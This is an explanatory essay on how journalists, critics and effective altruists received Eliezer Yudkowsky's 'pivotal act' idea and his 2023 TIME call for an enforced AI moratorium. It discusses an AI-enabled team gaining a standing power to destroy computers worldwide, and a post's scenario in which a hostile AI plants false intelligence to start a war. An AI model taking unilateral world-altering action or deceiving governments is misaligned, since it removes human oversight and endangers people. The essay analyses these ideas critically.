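# How journalists, critics and policymakers received the idea of a pivotal act

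## What a pivotal act is, and who had heard of it before 2023

Some AI safety researchers use the term "pivotal act" for a decisive action, usually one that advanced AI makes possible, that ends the danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI studies the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky's opponents Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no single text to argue with, but called him its central figure.

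The worry behind the term is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Foom & Doom 1* summarizes the scenario that Yudkowsky did most to spread, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, and the resulting AI does not inherently care whether humans live.

Yudkowsky gave the reasons at length in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of arguments about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full breadth of human ability). He argued that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure with a system strong enough to kill everyone, so the first serious attempt has to succeed. Time is also limited, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better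 algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, an agreement among the big developers to hold back would only postpone that date unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide.

A careful team therefore cannot save anyone merely by building a weak and harmless AI, because a less careful team will build a strong one a few months later. The careful team has to use its lead. Yudkowsky made this argument to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, on MIRI's Discord server on September 5, 2021. They discussed a period of between three months and two years in which very few groups have AGI. Yudkowsky said that during this period one of those groups must do something with its AI that will "flip the gameboard".

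### The definition and the edit of November 2021

Arbital was MIRI's reference site, and its entry *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky called it a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch and should not. He had academics in mind. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher who wants to write about driverless trucks and unemployment can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race each other to build AI. Each step has some merit, but the paper is still one small input among thousands.

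The entry illustrates the threshold with a card game. Someone deals from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces represent superintelligences, black for ruinous and red for good. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, because the dealing would continue.

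Several of the candidates that qualify on Arbital involve no force. One is raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are well beyond the smartest unenhanced ones. Another is scanning the brains of, say, fifty researchers and running them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them decades or centuries to work on alignment while little time passed outside. The more forceful candidate is an AI that prevents every hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies appears only as a borderline case. It is the entry closest to the halt Yudkowsky later argued for in public, an international ban that states would agree on and enforce.

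Until November 2021 the same page used "pivotal" for any event of this size, good or bad, and the first example on its list was an unaligned AI taking over the universe. On November 16, the day after the exchange with Ngo appeared on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, a participant in the comment thread rewrote the page with Yudkowsky's agreement. The participant argued that destroying the world looks far easier than saving it, so a question such as "how hard do pivotal acts tend to be?" has two very different answers if the word covers both. After the edit, "pivotal act" meant a good action that settles a win or greatly improves the odds of one, and the bad events were called "existential catastrophes". The participant added that in conversation people mostly used the word even more narrowly, for whatever would end the period in which a stranger's AI could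 kill everyone. That narrower sense is the one that matters for the later public disputes.

### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AI designing tiny self-replicating machines that operate in the open air. The machines spread over the Earth's surface and find and melt the GPUs, without harming anything else. *AGI Ruin* uses the phrase "burn all GPUs".

Destroying chips would not be enough to qualify as a pivotal act. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested using a nuclear weapon on every semiconductor factory on Earth, but Yudkowsky refused to call this pivotal. Within a generation, people would rebuild the factories or find better algorithms that let the old chips do the job, and the danger would return. Someone replied that anyone who truly expected death within two years should put a high value on ten more. To meet the definition in that thread, the machines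 that melted the GPUs would also have to stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, for as long as necessary. Other commenters objected that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers could study what the machines were looking for and disguise their products. The answer was that whoever could melt the GPUs could also take the further steps needed. Taken seriously, then, the GPU-melting example describes a standing power to inspect and destroy computers anywhere, held by whoever controls the AI.

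Yudkowsky said each time he gave this example that he was not proposing to do it. The machines would have to work without a mistake in a large, complicated environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to align, and an easier act would be better. He used the example to show roughly how much power an adequate act requires. He also used it to test schemes for aligning AI, many of which fail once someone asks whether they could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He concluded that no "pivotal weak acts" exist, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop the next developer.

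The example's other purpose was to let Yudkowsky talk about acts outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that the public treats as acceptable to discuss. He held that every act powerful enough to be pivotal lies outside it. Because he had no wish to carry out the example, he could still tell an indignant listener, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that."

The disclaimer is weak reassurance because it covers only the GPUs. In the same message, Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which he did not name, and that it was easier to align but also outside the Overton window. One forum reader asked whether the wording had ever reassured anyone who was concerned. Another said it did reassure them, since it marked the conversation as theoretical. In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are, which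 fits poorly with the first reason. The phrase was therefore meant both to avoid offense and to state the point bluntly, and an outsider who read it without the surrounding paragraphs would have had little chance of telling which was intended.

A political objection followed almost at once in the same LessWrong thread, where a reader asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government or a coalition of them to back the team. If not, the reader predicted, the nearest authority would arrest the team as soon as the act took place, confiscate the AI and force the team to apply it to other goals. Yudkowsky answered that machines able to find and melt every GPU could also melt other things, or credibly threaten to. But he conceded most of the point, saying that even if someone had solved alignment, he did not see how a team would realistically get into this position "in anything like the current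 world". He expected no current owner of a large AI laboratory, and no government with power over one, to go along knowingly. The closest he came to suggesting a path was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore.

The reader was not persuaded by Singapore, because a small state that had just destroyed a great deal of other people's valuable property would come under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure, and larger states would be tempted to take the AI. The reader added that nothing in Yudkowsky's earlier use of the term had suggested that politics was a serious part of the problem, and worried that nobody was working on it. A commenter elsewhere on the forum argued that if people burned the GPUs by human means, violence on that scale would unite the world against them, when the sensible aim was to unite the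 public and policymakers against AGI.

### The alternative: a pivotal process

The most developed criticism in 2022 came from Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he did not dispute that humanity needed to change course, but argued that many states, companies and other institutions should bring the change about piece by piece, which he called a pivotal process. He argued that a single laboratory planning to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its rivals into racing to act first, and would need staff willing to break property laws and cross state borders. As an example of a shared outcome, he imagined a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could disable any hardware running a rogue AI.

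Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this only sounded milder because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that declined. These are fair questions, and they apply to any ban on AI that has to be enforced, whether by one group or a hundred.

### Who outside the forums could have known

All of this was public, but few people outside a small circle seem to have looked. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, for example, Yudkowsky wrote that he would gladly settle for an AGI that carried out its pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, which he meant as a measure of how far the field was from success. Even inside the circle, the term spread late. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, dated the Arbital entry to 2015 but had only begun to hear people discuss the idea in 2020,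 and saw it spread quickly once MIRI published the 2021 conversations. Raemon thought that most people had picked up the word from context without reading the definition, and were already stretching it to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years.

In LessWrong's index *Pivotal Acts*, the Ngo exchange has 261 points and 152 comments, a large response for the site. Its estimated reading time of 99 minutes is a considerable barrier for readers outside the forum. An April 2022 post on using mathematical AIs for pivotal acts has 10 points. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch wrote that acquaintances in or near the effective altruism and rationality communities argued, "sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously", for forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects. These two overlapping movements supplied much of the early interest in AI risk. Critch noted with relief that the successful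 AI laboratories did not appear to share the view that other projects should be forcibly shut down.

People outside the alignment field were most likely to come across the idea through Scott Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, which had many readers who never visited an alignment forum. On January 18, 2022, he reviewed the Ngo debate there in *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022). As its title indicates, the review was about agents, and it discussed whether an AI that people build as a tool can remain one. It told outsiders that the debate existed, and curious readers could have gone on to find the example of melting GPUs.

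Beyond that, a search of the open web for "pivotal act" in this sense finds hardly anything from before 2023 except forum pages, though a newspaper archive may hold a stray mention. Searches of the preprint server where AI researchers post most of their papers find no use of the term before 2023 either. The earliest is in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a February 2023 paper on how to get useful work safely out of AI models that only make predictions. It came from within AI safety, so it is weak evidence that the idea had spread beyond that field.

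The paper also uses the term in just the loose way that Arbital tried to guard against. It puts "pivotal act" in quotation marks and applies it to anything that would substantially decrease the overall existential risk from AI. Its first candidate is producing AI safety research. Ngo had suggested much the same to Yudkowsky in 2021. Yudkowsky rejected the idea because he thought an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, which he considered more dangerous than engineering tiny machines. Another candidate is a model's forecast that the world will be in ruins after the launch of some AGI, which persuades the AGI's creators not to launch it.

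Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced by airstrikes if necessary. Readers who first came across him there had probably never heard of a pivotal act.

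## The TIME article and the first public reaction, March and April 2023

Yudkowsky wrote the article in reply to an open letter published the same day, March 29, 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, issued the letter, and more than a thousand people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky called the proposed pause an improvement but declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

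Yudkowsky's reasons were a shortened version of those in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like present conditions, was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first AI proposals to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, so a six-month pause would not help. The article mentioned neither pivotal acts nor melting GPUs, so outsiders who objected to it that spring were objecting to a ban and to how he wanted states to enforce it.

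### The proposal

Yudkowsky began with a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations on thousands of chips that produce a new AI model. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. If the United States went first, China had to be able to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. He would have liked one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and not on text from the internet, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated matters. The day after publication, he told a podcast interviewer that he wanted the exception because he did not expect anyone to solve alignment in a few years of waiting, and he hoped that biology would make people smarter in the meantime. Raising human intelligence had also been one of the peaceful candidates for a pivotal act on Arbital.

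Existing large GPU clusters would shut down. States would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI and lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. They would also track every GPU sold and immediately make agreements with one another to keep banned work from moving abroad.

The article then described how countries in the agreement should enforce the moratorium. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also say explicitly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The nuclear powers among them should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large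 training runs.

Most of the later dispute arose from two gaps in the wording. Yudkowsky wrote of the moratorium "being violated" by a country outside the agreement, though a country cannot break an agreement it has not joined. His sentence about nuclear exchange also did not specify who would fire first.

He repeated the proposal that April in a six-minute talk at the TED conference. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he called it his "best bad take" and asked for a coalition willing to risk war "to destroy an unmonitored datacenter in a non-signatory country". He dropped the article's sentence about nuclear risk and added the word "unmonitored", which suggests that a country outside the treaty could avoid a strike by letting inspectors in. The article had not offered that option. He told the audience that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

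### Four acts that readers ran together

In the article, Yudkowsky answered the question he had put to Critch in 2022 about countries that decline to take part. But a strike under a treaty differs from a pivotal act, and from two other things that critics accused him of wanting.

| | Who acts | On what authority | With what means | After what warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | The team that controls the first sufficiently powerful AI | Its own judgment | The AI itself, for example by melting the world's GPUs | Probably none, since a warning would give rivals time to respond |
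| Treaty strike | A coalition of states, some of them with nuclear weapons | A treaty among the members, which the target may never have signed | Conventional bombs on a data center | A public policy, announced long before |
| Nuclear first strike | One nuclear-armed state or an alliance | The decision of its own leaders | Nuclear weapons | Perhaps a threat |
| Attack by individuals | One person or a small group | None | Guns, homemade bombs or whatever else they can get | Usually none |

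In TIME, Yudkowsky proposed enforcing a treaty with military strikes, and he had argued on the forums that somebody would need to carry out a pivotal act. He rejected the other two.

Like the pivotal act, the treaty strike destroys computers belonging to people who never agreed to the rule, to stop an AI that does not exist yet. But more people can block the strike beforehand. A team with a powerful AI has to persuade only itself, whereas a coalition has to persuade several governments, and the voters behind some of them, before it has a policy. In that respect the plan in TIME is closer to Critch's pivotal process than to the act Yudkowsky had defended against him.

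### What the news outlets quoted

News outlets seized on the airstrike within days, but they differed a good deal in how much of the passage around it they kept.

The data center trade press gave the most complete account. Data Center Dynamics ran the headline *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* and quoted the whole enforcement passage, including the calls for multinational agreements and GPU tracking, but left out the sentence about nuclear exchange.

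Sawdah Bhaimiya's Business Insider article, *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, led with the "indefinite and worldwide" ban and quoted the airstrike sentence in full, including its condition that the country be outside the agreement. Futurism quoted the same words. Neither story included the preceding line, in which Yudkowsky asked states to make agreements, so readers saw "the agreement" mentioned without having been told of one. Futurism made this worse by writing that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used, and by filing the story under the words "ai expert bomb datacenters".

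Other coverage dropped the condition entirely. AI Magazine's headline, *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed*, kept the word "rogue" but didn't explain what would make a data center rogue. Gianluca Riccio, writing on the website of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, told readers that an expert considered bombing data centers the only way to stop AI. That reverses the TIME article, in which a ban stops AI and bombing is for a country that builds a cluster anyway.

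Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* made a different error, reporting in its opening paragraphs that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. The middle of the story quoted both the airstrike sentence and the nuclear sentence in full, and neither supports this claim. The headline is harsh but defensible, since Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war and expected advanced AI to cause extinction.

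Vice also had a better argument, which doesn't depend on the mistake. The most likely parties to such a strike were the United States and China, and either would treat an airstrike as the start of a war. The Americans had recently shot down a Chinese balloon and were unlikely to ignore the bombing of a data center in San Antonio. Nuclear weapons already exist and their effects are known, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario might never be built. Vice was more worried about scams and about facial recognition that had put innocent Black people in jail. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that Washington and Beijing remain rivals who do not believe in the danger. Yudkowsky was describing a world in which both had come to believe in it, and he agreed that the governments of 2023 were far from that.

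None of these outlets linked the article to pivotal acts, although *AGI Ruin* had been public for nine months and offered a hostile reporter more alarming material than the TIME article did.

### The charge of calling for violence

The most forceful attack came in early April from Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires. In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, he quoted the nuclear sentence word for word and dismissed Yudkowsky's later clarifications as attempts to obfuscate it. His own summary was less exact. He left out the proposed agreement and wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to bomb any country that tried to build new GPU clusters. He also wrote that Yudkowsky preferred a higher risk of nuclear war to "the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot", although the article concerned much stronger systems than the chatbots of 2023.

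Solana wrote that it was risky to build something its makers do not understand, and he wanted more openness from the companies. But he argued that the only violence in the story that was not speculation was the violence Yudkowsky had just justified. He recalled that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Some scientists took the fear seriously enough to consider stopping, but it proved groundless.

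Solana doubted that people who predicted extinction and then went on podcasts really meant it. He compared them to people who call abortion murder, whom he had never quite believed, because he thought anyone who believed a building down the street was killing babies would surely do something violent about it. He also warned that unstable listeners might believe the prediction strongly enough to act, and closed with "You're going to get someone killed."

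Yudkowsky's defenders thought it was inconsistent of Solana to blame the same people for failing to be violent and for causing violence. The two claims can both be true, because a speaker who half believes something can convince a listener to believe it fully. The first claim is the weaker one, since someone can be certain of a catastrophe and still refuse to bomb anything, either because bombing is wrong or because it would not help. Yudkowsky gave the second reason at TED when the host asked where he drew the line. He answered that he had never proposed that individuals use violence, and that the decisive argument against it was that it would not work. That argument will not restrain someone who thinks violence would work.

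Other critics ignored the enforcement and attacked the forecast. *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a Bloomberg Opinion column reprinted in BusinessWorld, gives several examples. Matt Parlmer, who founded a machine-tool company, called Yudkowsky and his allies "hardline anti-AI cultists" and argued that a shutdown would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. The biology exception would have met part of that complaint, but Yudkowsky was ready to give it up. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, told his staff about a picture book he had made with AI for his nine-year-old, in which stuffed animals play a World Cup. The book is evidence that the AI systems of 2023 were useful and fun, but Yudkowsky had not denied this.

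### The White House briefing of March 30

The article came up at a White House press briefing the day after it appeared. According to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), most of the session was about Russia's arrest of the reporter Evan Gershkovich and a school shooting in Nashville. Late in the session, Jean-Pierre called on Peter Doocy of Fox News, who asked about the article.

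Doocy brought up the open letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" within the government. Doocy then mentioned an expert from MIRI who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People in the room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who complimented Doocy's delivery. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre returned to the comprehensive process and added that officials had seen the letter and understood its concerns.

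Doocy did not name Yudkowsky or mention airstrikes, a treaty or nuclear weapons. People laughed at the mention of extinction and at how Doocy put it, so the laughter isn't evidence of what the Biden administration thought of bombing data centers. Jean-Pierre's answer was about the letter that Yudkowsky had refused to sign, not his article. Doocy's last question was whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Yudkowsky had raised that subject only in passing in TIME, where he wrote that none of the danger depends on whether AI is conscious. Jean-Pierre replied that the government took the matter very seriously, thanked Doocy for the drama and moved on.

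Fox News reported the exchange and Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium, but did not mention the airstrikes. Jean-Pierre had referred its reporters to the National Security Council, which had not commented after more than 24 hours. Senators from both parties did discuss AI with the network, but they talked about holding hearings and applying existing standards of ethics and privacy. In The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023) gave the day of the briefing as Friday instead of Thursday and described Jean-Pierre as responding to a letter from MIRI.

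Yudkowsky's supporters were pleased to have got that far. Several compared the scene to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film in which officials and television hosts joke about an approaching comet. One sympathetic blogger thought the article's bluntness might have earned it the attention, but would still have left out the two sentences critics quoted most. The briefing partly supports that view, since Doocy chose the line about everyone dying, which would have been in the article even without those two sentences.

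### The addenda of March 30 and 31

Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence on Twitter, and his replies were soon added to copies of the article on the forums. In the first, dated March 30, he argued that politics rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and the police may shoot those who try to escape. Likewise, a treaty that has any effect may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit such consequences openly, and complained that critics were now punishing him for doing so. He said anyone was free to argue that the treaty did not justify the force it would require.

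He then distinguished lawful force, which a state or treaty announces in advance and people can avoid by obeying the rules, from unlawful force. His example was local rules against new housing. He thinks these rules are wrong and knows that the state will enforce them, but he does not endorse shooting a city councilor who upholds them. In his view, a shooter who called the councilor the violent one would be misusing language. He added that lawful force is not always right and unlawful force not always wrong, and that one can make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt. This concession means that the distinction alone does not settle whether an attack by an individual could ever be justified.

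The distinction works well against the people who equated a call for a treaty with a call for terrorism. It works less well for the strike Yudkowsky had described, because the target would be a country outside the treaty, which had not accepted the rule or the penalty as a member that cheats has. The strike would still have two marks of lawful force, since the policy would be public and the target could avoid the bombs by not building the datacenter. But the rule would lack authority over the country it was applied to.

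In the second addendum, of March 31, Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He did not dispute that most agreements, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only the states that sign them, and he agreed that an alliance threatening to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The raid shows that a state can carry out such a strike without starting a general war. It is a poor precedent for the legality of such strikes, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it despite Israel's claim of self-defense.

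The United Nations Charter allows states to use force against one another only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. In Yudkowsky's example, the country building the GPU farm was Russia, which could veto authorization. The coalition would then have to claim self-defense and argue that building a GPU farm amounts to an attack on its members. That argument is not absurd if the forecast of extinction is right, but the legal case rests entirely on that forecast, which the builder disputes.

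Yudkowsky also wrote in the first addendum as though any effective treaty depended on the readiness to use force, and at TED he extended this to international agreements in general. A LessWrong commenter objected that many agreements on trade, climate and disarmament hold because members want good relations and expect others to stop complying if they themselves stop. The commenter is right about those agreements, but it is less clear that reciprocity could sustain a ban on a technology that could give a decisive advantage to whoever cheats.

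In the rest of the second addendum, Yudkowsky denied having suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He said he meant that the allies should be ready to bomb a dangerous data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to answer with nuclear ones, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He argued that the allies should announce this well in advance, because wars start when one side misjudges what the other will fight over. In his example, if Britain, the United States and China believed that a Russian GPU farm might kill everyone, they would destroy it whatever Russia threatened, so it was better for Russia to know. He noted that this held even if the three countries were wrong about the AI.

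The article supports Yudkowsky on the question of who would fire first. Every state that confronts a nuclear power runs some risk of nuclear exchange, and running that risk is different from launching. But he also maintained that his meaning was obvious to any reader who hadn't been misled by someone else. A LessWrong commenter who reposted his reply disagreed, because some of the forum's own readers appeared to have misread the article on their own.

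### Objections from effective altruists

The article was awkward for the effective altruism movement, which had done a lot to promote concern about AI. Its members were still dealing with the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. On its online forum, many admired Yudkowsky's candor. Others thought his proposal was dangerous, and their objections were often more precise than those in the press because they shared his premise that AI might kill everyone.

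One commenter accepted that the plan made sense for somebody who, like Yudkowsky, was more than 99% sure of extinction, but called it "absolutely insane" for those who, like the commenter, put the chance below 20%. A MIRI staff member answered that a 15% risk of extinction would still make AI far more frightening than nuclear war. That comparison does not settle the matter, because a small reduction in the larger danger may not be worth a large increase in the smaller one. The commenter rightly asked how likely a large nuclear war would be after an American strike on a Chinese data center, and how much of the AI risk the policy would remove. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, the LessWrong thread on the article, another reader put the risk of ruin at about 1% and thought restrictive AI rules posed threats of their own.

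A longer post on the forum argued that the threat would fail. In its example, Xi Jinping becomes convinced of the danger and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or see Silicon Valley bombed. The author put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%, because giving in would invite further ultimatums. The Americans would instead speed up their research and hide their data centers, and China would have to back down or start a war. A coalition would face the same choice with any nuclear power that stayed out of it.

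The example works well because it puts an American reader in the target's position. The target in Yudkowsky's case would face most of the world instead of one rival, but the author argued that governments frightened enough to form such a coalition could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research, and could cut a holdout off from chips, trade and the internet. A commenter elsewhere on the forum pointed out that diplomacy and sanctions would come first under Yudkowsky's plan too. It remained in dispute whether announcing the last resort in advance makes a holdout more likely to give way.

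The post also warned that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. It could spread false intelligence that a nuclear-armed country had a cluster, like the reports of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and lead the coalition to start a war.

Some objections drew on the history of arms control. A commenter under the forum's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, noted that nuclear weapons had spread much less than experts once feared. States had occasionally used force to stop that spread, but never under anything as sweeping as a treaty to bomb every suspected reactor. Someone else added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria to the example of Osirak. The reply was that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia over Ukraine. A practical objection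 was that even if sales of new chips stopped, people might gather the many old GPUs in home computers and cryptocurrency farms into training centers.

Members also argued about how the article would affect their cause. One expected it to damage their credibility with people who took alignment seriously but wanted to use AI for good. Another replied that extreme demands sometimes raise support for moderate ones. A third sent the article to four friends outside the movement. One came away thinking that AI development should slow down drastically, and another favored safeguards but found the piece overwrought. This was a small sample, but more evidence than anyone else offered. Another commenter predicted that messages like this would lead to terrorist attacks on GPU clusters or on people who work in AI. Someone replied that this was overconfident, and that people have to be able to discuss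 a danger even if the discussion makes somebody less safe.

Some members objected on moral grounds. Since the FTX scandal, the movement had kept telling its members not to do wrong for the sake of its goals. The longer post asked what would happen if Uganda built an AI to cure a disease among its people, and outsiders whose treaty it had never signed ordered it to stop and then bombed it. Another member thought it was time to take seriously the warnings against naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing something crazy-sounding because a quick calculation of expected benefits favors it. A defender of the article answered that wanting a treaty "with teeth" does not justify other extreme ideas. The critic replied that the phrase hid Yudkowsky's proposal to attack countries whether or not they had signed.

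## The TESCREAL argument that the proposals show extremism, 2023–2026

Most of the effective altruists who objected to Yudkowsky's TIME article treated it as his mistake alone. Émile Torres, a philosopher who had belonged to effective altruist circles from 2009 to 2019, thought it followed from beliefs that many people there shared. Torres had published dozens of articles defending longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. At the end of 2019 they announced that its wide acceptance would be a catastrophe. By the time the TIME article appeared, Torres had been warning for more than three years that such beliefs could justify extreme measures.

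### The acronym and the 2024 paper

Torres coined the word TESCREAL while writing an academic paper with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and is known for her work on the harms of existing AI. Torres explained in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) that the two had grown tired of repeating seven long words. The article appeared in Truthdig, an American online magazine for which Torres was then editing a series on eugenics.

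The letters in TESCREAL follow roughly the order in which the seven movements appeared. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to turn humans into a superior "posthuman" species. Torres regards the next three as variations on it. Extropianism was the name of the organized transhumanist movement around 1990, singularitarians look forward to a moment when technology advances faster than anyone can follow, and cosmists expect people to merge with machines and eventually upload their minds. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, and the last two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

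Torres defined "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same article, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Examples under the second definition included Yudkowsky, Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried. That definition covers far more people, and being linked to an idea is weak evidence of what someone would do for it.

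The paper appeared in 2024 in *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet. On DAIR's web page introducing it, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They answer that the moral outlook behind much of the effort to build it comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they think the old eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism survive in the movements that want AGI.

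Gebru and Torres's other main claim is that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody has defined what it should do, whereas engineers can test a system built for a particular job against the demands of that job. They therefore recommend building systems with a limited, well-defined purpose, as Jaiswal (2025) notes in a summary of the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. This objection to AGI does not depend on the claims about eugenics, and it does not concern airstrikes. Torres made the charge of extremism at length elsewhere.

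### How the argument runs

In 2023 Torres set out the charge in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. It combines a vision of the future with a way of making moral decisions:

1. If humanity survives and spreads into space, the future could hold an almost unlimited amount of value, because trillions of people or far more could live there, most of them as digital minds.
2. The right action is the one with the highest expected value. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, counting people who do not exist yet.
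3. A disaster that rules out this future loses nearly everything. A disaster that kills billions but leaves enough survivors to rebuild loses very little by comparison.
4. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of a permanent loss is therefore worth a huge number of present deaths.
5. True believers who expect AGI to cause that loss have no reason to rule out any means of stopping it.

If the end justifies the means and the end is paradise, Torres asked, "then what exactly is off the table"?

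The arithmetic comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If there is a 1% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² lives, the expected number is 10⁵⁰. Reducing the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then gain 10³⁰ expected lives. In the passage Torres quotes, Bostrom called such a reduction worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰, so his inputs give a result ten billion times larger than the one he stated. The error doesn't affect the argument, since either number is far larger than the eight billion people now alive.

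Torres claims only that the premises "could easily lead" true believers to violence. That is a fair worry about how people might behave, but the step from the premises to violence is weaker as logic. Someone who maximizes expected value also has to count the consequences of a war or a murder, including the chance that it will fail or make the danger worse, and will often find that such acts do more harm than good. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason at TED when he said that violence by individuals would not work. But Torres is right that this limit depends on a calculation, and a frightened person may get a different answer.

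### Bostrom, Häggström and the TIME article

Torres took the early evidence from three of Bostrom's works. In 2002, by Torres's account, Bostrom wanted to keep preemptive aggression available to protect the posthuman future. In 2013 he argued that minute reductions in existential risk might be morally better than saving billions of living people. In 2019 he urged serious consideration of highly invasive global surveillance to prevent the destruction of industrial civilization. Torres conceded that, at the time of their first warnings, these ideas were "buried in the academic literature" and nobody in the movement was calling for preemptive violence. The surveillance proposal is also weak evidence of utopian thinking, since people with no interest in space colonies or digital minds would also want to prevent the collapse of civilization.

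Torres's worry dated from 2018, when they read *Here Be Dragons* by Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar generally sympathetic to longtermism. Häggström imagines the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Nobody knows who or where he is, so a president who took Bostrom's calculation literally might launch a nuclear attack on all of Germany. In 2023 Torres called the scenario "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky was advocating.

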